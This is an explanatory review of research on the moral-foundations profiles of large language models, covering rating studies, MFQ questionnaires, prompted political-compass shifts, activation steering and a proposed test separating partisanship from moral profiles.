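The prompt allowed the models to add a comment explaining each rating. Kirgis scored these explanations with FrameAxis, which measures how strongly a text's words relate to a vice-virtue axis. The xAI models used less language of care and fairness than the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The pattern across models resembled the one in the ratings. This agreement between two quite different measurements is useful, but they aren't independent, because each explanation justifies a rating that the same model had just given.

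For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were farther from the human baseline than the smaller and earlier ones. They rated loyalty and authority violations lower and care, fairness and liberty violations higher. Kirgis considers this perhaps the most significant finding. It doesn't show that capability causes the gap, because newer models differ from older ones in size, training data and fine-tuning. Kirgis acknowledges that the study can't isolate which stage of training produces the differences, and that it relies on few vignettes and a single human sample.

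Kirgis did not measure the models' political leaning separately, so the study shows that models differ in more than one direction, but not that models with the same leaning have different moral profiles.

### Do newer models show the same pattern?

Nobody seems to have repeated the study on 2026 models, but several studies from this year used similar material. Their results agree most on loyalty. The table shows how four models ranked wrongs, from worst to least bad, in the forced-choice experiment by Wasson and colleagues. It includes only the models that had an averaged ranking.

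| Rank | GPT-5.2 and Gemini | DeepSeek | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical harm | Physical harm | Physical harm |
| 2 | Sanctity | Liberty | Liberty |
| 3 | Liberty | Sanctity | Sanctity |
| 4 | Fairness | Fairness | Fairness |
| 5 | Emotional harm | Emotional harm | Authority |
| 6 | Authority | Authority | Emotional harm |
| 7 | Loyalty | Loyalty | Loyalty |

Any two of these rankings agree on at least 19 of the 21 pairs. Grok's political positions stood out in the Swedish study, but its moral ranking is nearly the same as the other models'. Models with different politics may therefore have similar moral profiles, which is the reverse of the usual worry. However, the rankings don't show the size of the gaps, and the individual choices behind these averages are quite unstable. Most people in a similar experiment also put physical harm first and disloyalty last, so this order alone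 is not a sign of liberal values.

Zhang and colleagues found even closer agreement. Ten models rated people who were each described by two acts, and the correlation between two models' ratings averaged 0.94. But the acts ranged from grave crimes to self-sacrifice, and almost any two raters would agree on most of those comparisons. The high correlation is therefore weak evidence of agreement on close cases, where differences in moral priorities would matter most.

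Questionnaires have shown clearer differences. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the MFQ and six other psychological tests in April 2026, five times each in English and Chinese. Most models scored higher on care and fairness than on the binding foundations, but DeepSeek-V3.2 was relatively high on authority and sanctity. Two Claude models had almost the same profile across all seven tests, while two Gemini models had clearly different ones. Given a new set of answers, a classifier identified the model that had produced it 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

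The differences between models are much larger than the noise between runs of the same test, but they are less reliable when the test changes. When Shao and colleagues reworded the instructions in June, the MFQ answers changed more than those on any other test, although updates to the models could also have contributed. The models gave no valid answer to 27% of the loyalty items and 22% of the sanctity items after up to five attempts. The researchers averaged whichever items a model answered, so two loyalty scores may be based on different questions.

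The models in the Norwegian study had different moral profiles. Google's Gemma 4 scored about six points above the human average on both care (33.0 against 26.7) and fairness (33.3 against 27.0), but close to it on the binding foundations. Two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models also scored above the human average on fairness, but their sanctity scores were at least as high as their care and fairness scores. A person with the Qwen3 models' profile would fit neither the typical liberal nor the typical conservative pattern.

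### Where each foundation moves a model on the political compass

Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, gave 12 models a moral outlook and measured their resulting political positions. The models included GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and nine smaller open models. In the main version, the prompt presented answers to the MFQ's six items for one foundation as the model's own, either all agreeing with the items or all disagreeing. The model then took the Political Compass Test.

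The shift is the model's position after endorsing a foundation minus its position after rejecting it. Negative numbers mean a move toward the economic left or toward social libertarianism. The angle follows from the two average shifts:

angle = arctan (size of social shift ÷ size of economic shift)

An angle of 0° means a purely economic move, and 90° means a purely social one. The last column measures how similar the direction was across the 12 models. It is 1 if they all moved in the same direction and near 0 if their directions were scattered.

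| Foundation | Economic shift | Social shift | Angle from the economic axis | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 | 32.5° | 0.57 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 | 30.8° | 0.61 |
| Loyalty | +1.81 | +5.36 | 71.3° | 0.63 |
| Authority | +2.90 | +6.80 | 66.9° | 0.87 |
| Sanctity | +0.61 | +4.83 | 82.8° | 0.58 |

Care and fairness both move models toward the libertarian left of the political compass, in directions less than two degrees apart. In the three other kinds of prompt that Yuan and colleagues tried, the directions differ by only 2.3 to 3.9 degrees. If one model's outputs relied entirely on care and another's entirely on fairness, the compass would place them in about the same spot. Since two political axes barely distinguish these foundations, one axis can hardly do better. These figures are averages over models that agreed only moderately, so the compass might separate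 the two foundations better in a particular model.

The binding foundations mainly move models along the social axis, while care and fairness mainly move them along the economic axis, so using both axes helps separate the two groups of foundations. Sanctity has less than a tenth of fairness's effect on the economic coordinate, so a score based only on economic questions would contain almost no information about sanctity.

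### A cause, or a learned stereotype?

Yuan and colleagues describe their subject as the causal relationship between moral values and political positions. The experiment shows that the prompt causes the shift, since nothing else changed between the two conditions, but not that a model's usual moral profile causes its usual politics. A model trained on millions of political arguments has probably learned that people who stress authority tend to be conservative, and it could use that association to imitate them.

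Two of the other prompts support this reading. In one, the model predicted how a person with the given moral answers would respond to the compass. Endorsing care moved the coordinates by −5.86 and −4.94, much like the first-person result. In the other, the model played a political strategist choosing positions that would appeal to such a voter, and the shifts grew to −7.39 and −5.31. Because the first-person result is so close to the prediction about other people, the model's "own view" may also be a prediction of what such people would say.

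Two results count against a possible objection to the design, that models are just copying the answers in the prompt. A prompt full of "agree" answers may lead a model to agree with whatever comes next, but that would push all five foundations in the same direction, and the binding foundations moved models the opposite way from care and fairness. Models also shifted in the same directions when the prompt had no list of answers and only told them that they strongly endorsed or rejected a foundation.

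The two conditions also differ far more than real voters do. In the questionnaire data published in 2012, conservatives on average agreed with the care statements only 0.55 points less than liberals did, on a scale from 0 to 5. Few people of any party reject care outright. The shifts therefore exaggerate how much politics would change with a realistic change in moral outlook.

The study compares models with people on utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize overall welfare, but not on the five foundations. People who leaned toward utilitarian judgments were 0.77 points further right on the economic axis than people who leaned against them, and 1.86 points more authoritarian. The models shifted in the same directions, by 2.35 points on the economic axis and 1.95 points toward authoritarianism, so their economic shift was about three times the human difference.

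*Moral Priming* (Kwakernaak, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, suggests that the convergence of care and fairness also occurs outside the Political Compass Test. Kwakernaak had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 and Mistral Large 3 complete a Dutch voting test of 30 statements for 160 invented voters. Each voter's description hinted at some combination of the five foundations without naming a party. Profiles that combined care and fairness with one or two other foundations most closely matched the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, except with Gemini, where the closest match was sometimes another party, NSC.

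The same moral outlook also matched different parties depending on the model. The nationalist PVV was among the three closest parties for 96 of the 160 voters when Gemini filled in the test, compared with 53 for Claude. The models were least consistent about loyalty. When Kwakernaak rephrased the description of a voter who valued only loyalty, the answers varied over four times as much as for a voter who valued only care. That makes sense, because it is hard to infer someone's views on housing policy, for example, from their loyalty to their country or community.

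### Do models separate the foundations internally?

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied the activations of 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model's network produces as it processes a text. For each foundation, the researchers averaged the activations for about 200 vignettes and subtracted the average for vignettes that only break a social norm, which gave them a direction in the space of activations. They checked whether Reddit posts that people had labeled with that foundation lay further along this direction than posts without moral content.

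The moral foundations were only weakly separated in the seven base models, which had not yet gone through the fine-tuning that makes a chatbot. At the layer with the clearest separation, the median AUC across these models ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority. Guessing would give 0.5, and Mformer, the trained classifier described earlier, scored at least 0.83 on its own test data. Picking the best layer makes the separation look somewhat better than it is. Yu and colleagues call the foundations "highly separable", which seems too strong for these figures.

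The more convincing result is that some of this structure exists before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then made care more distinct in one Llama model and all five foundations less distinct in one Qwen model. Two models could therefore end up with different moral representations even if they had learned from similar text.

The foundations fell roughly into three groups: care alone, sanctity alone, and fairness, loyalty and authority together. The individualizing and binding groups did not appear. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and sanctity stood apart from the other foundations. Loyalty and authority were almost indistinguishable in all 14. Yu and colleagues suspect that training which rewards compliance draws fairness, loyalty and authority together. This is the second study, after Kirgis's, in which care and fairness did not form a pair, although one compared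 representations within models and the other compared ratings across models. Both results suggest that a score treating care and fairness as interchangeable suits people better than models.

Yu and colleagues also used a technique called steering, in which they added a foundation's direction to a model's activations while it answered the MFQ-2. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose or fell in proportion to the amount they added. Steering lowered the models' scores on a standard test of general knowledge by at most 2.25 percentage points.

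Steering had much less effect on the models' stated political views. The researchers pushed each model from authority toward care and asked it to place its political views on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). If moral concerns drove political identity in models, the answers should have become more liberal. They did in only 4 of the 14 models, while they hardly moved in 4 others and became slightly more conservative in 6. The largest change between the strongest push toward authority and the strongest push toward care was only about 0.27 points.

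The researchers attribute this partly to fine-tuning that discourages chatbots from stating political views. That probably explains why four models, all fine-tuned, did not move, but not why three base models became more liberal and four more conservative. A single question is also a noisy measure. Still, describing a moral outlook in words moved models a long way politically in the compass experiment, while strengthening the moral concept inside them did not reliably do so here. That is roughly what one would expect if the prompts worked through the models' knowledge of political stereotypes.

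### What this adds to the dispute about harm

Yu and colleagues argue that their results support the view that morality has several foundations over Schein and Gray's harm-based account. Their argument has the same gap as the one based on how human ratings cluster. The directions come from vignettes on different subjects, such as cheating, disobedience and degrading acts, and a language model would represent those subjects differently even if every moral judgment were based on harm.

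Testing Schein and Gray's account would take a different experiment. Researchers could use ratings of how much each act hurts someone to find a direction for perceived harm in a model's activations, and then remove it. If the model stopped judging disloyalty and impurity as wrong, those judgments would depend on perceived harm in that model. If it stopped condemning cruelty but still condemned disloyalty and impurity, the foundations would have separate bases. Either result would describe how models process human writing, and Yu and colleagues say the internal structure they found is not a direct test of how human morality works.

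### A test that would settle the question

The most direct test would score the same outputs for both partisanship and moral foundations. Researchers could give many models the same neutrally worded policy questions and ask one group of readers which political side each answer takes. A second group would mark which foundations the answer's argument relies on. The groups should be separate because a reader who has just marked an answer as conservative may be quicker to see an appeal to authority in it. Neither group should see the other's labels or know which model wrote the answer.

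The analysis would then ask how much of the variation in each foundation the partisanship score leaves unexplained. Measurement error complicates this, because noise in either score lowers the correlation between them and makes the profile seem to contain extra information. The standard correction is:

unexplained share = 1 − r² ÷ (reliability of foundation score × reliability of partisanship score)

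Here r is the correlation between the two scores across models. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects lasting differences between models. If r is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, the unexplained share is 1 − 0.25 ÷ 0.56, or 55%. If both reliabilities are 0.5, it is 1 − 0.25 ÷ 0.25, or zero. So we can't tell from the correlation alone how much the profile adds.

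Researchers should estimate the reliability of the moral profiles from different questions, wordings and sets of readers, because repeating an identical prompt leaves out the effects of wording and would overstate reliability. They should also subtract each model's average across the five foundations before the analysis. Otherwise, a model that moralizes about everything would score high on all five, and the variation that partisanship doesn't explain would partly measure how much models moralize rather than which concerns they stress.

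The number of models matters as much as the number of answers. With nine models, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.87, which is too wide to tell whether the true correlation is positive or negative. With 100 models, the interval for the same correlation is 0.34 to 0.63. Models from the same developer are often near-copies of each other, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

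If moral profiles vary in ways the partisanship score doesn't explain, the last step would be to check whether that variation predicts anything useful, such as the advice a model gives on personal dilemmas or how much conservative and liberal readers trust its answers. Researchers could predict these outcomes for held-out models, first from the partisanship score alone and then from the score and the profile together. If adding the profile doesn't improve the predictions, people choosing between models can ignore it.

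### The same comparison for people

Human data give an idea of what to expect. The table estimates the correlation between each foundation and conservatism from the liberal and conservative averages published in 2012, taking the mean of the relevance and agreement halves of the questionnaire. It assumes two equal groups and a standard deviation of 0.9 points within each, so the figures are rough:

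r = d ÷ √(d² + 4), where d = gap ÷ 0.9

| Foundation | Conservatives minus liberals | Estimated correlation with conservatism | Variation left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.56 | −0.30 | 91% |
| Fairness | −0.69 | −0.36 | 87% |
| Loyalty | +0.30 | 0.16 | 97% |
| Authority | +0.82 | 0.41 | 83% |
| Sanctity | +1.05 | 0.50 | 75% |

Some of the unexplained variation is noise. In the Facebook study, the questionnaire's consistency was 0.64 for fairness and 0.87 for sanctity. If political identification has a reliability of 0.9, the correction above lowers the unexplained share to about 78% for fairness and 68% for sanctity. Voelkel and Brandt found a steeper relationship for sanctity, with a slope of 0.34 per step. If political identification has a standard deviation of 1.7 steps, that slope would mean a correlation of about 0.64 and leave about half of the reliable variation unexplained.

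By any of these estimates, a person's politics leaves about half or more of their moral profile unexplained. The 85% figure for the weighted sum is consistent with this because it compares group averages, which hide differences between individuals on the same side. A language model is a single case, like one person, so the individual figures are the better comparison.

Models might differ only slightly in any respect, because developers train them on similar text and toward similar goals. Or companies might all move their models toward the political center without changing their moral language, in which case most of the remaining differences would be in the models' moral profiles.

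No published study appears to have tested whether language models with similar political leanings have different moral profiles. Shao and colleagues come closest. They measured the foundations repeatedly in nine models and showed that the differences between models persist. They also measured support for hierarchy between social groups, which is related to politics, but they had no left-right score. They say researchers still need to find out when such profiles predict behavior. They published their raw data, so another team could add a partisanship test for the same models while the companies keep those versions available.
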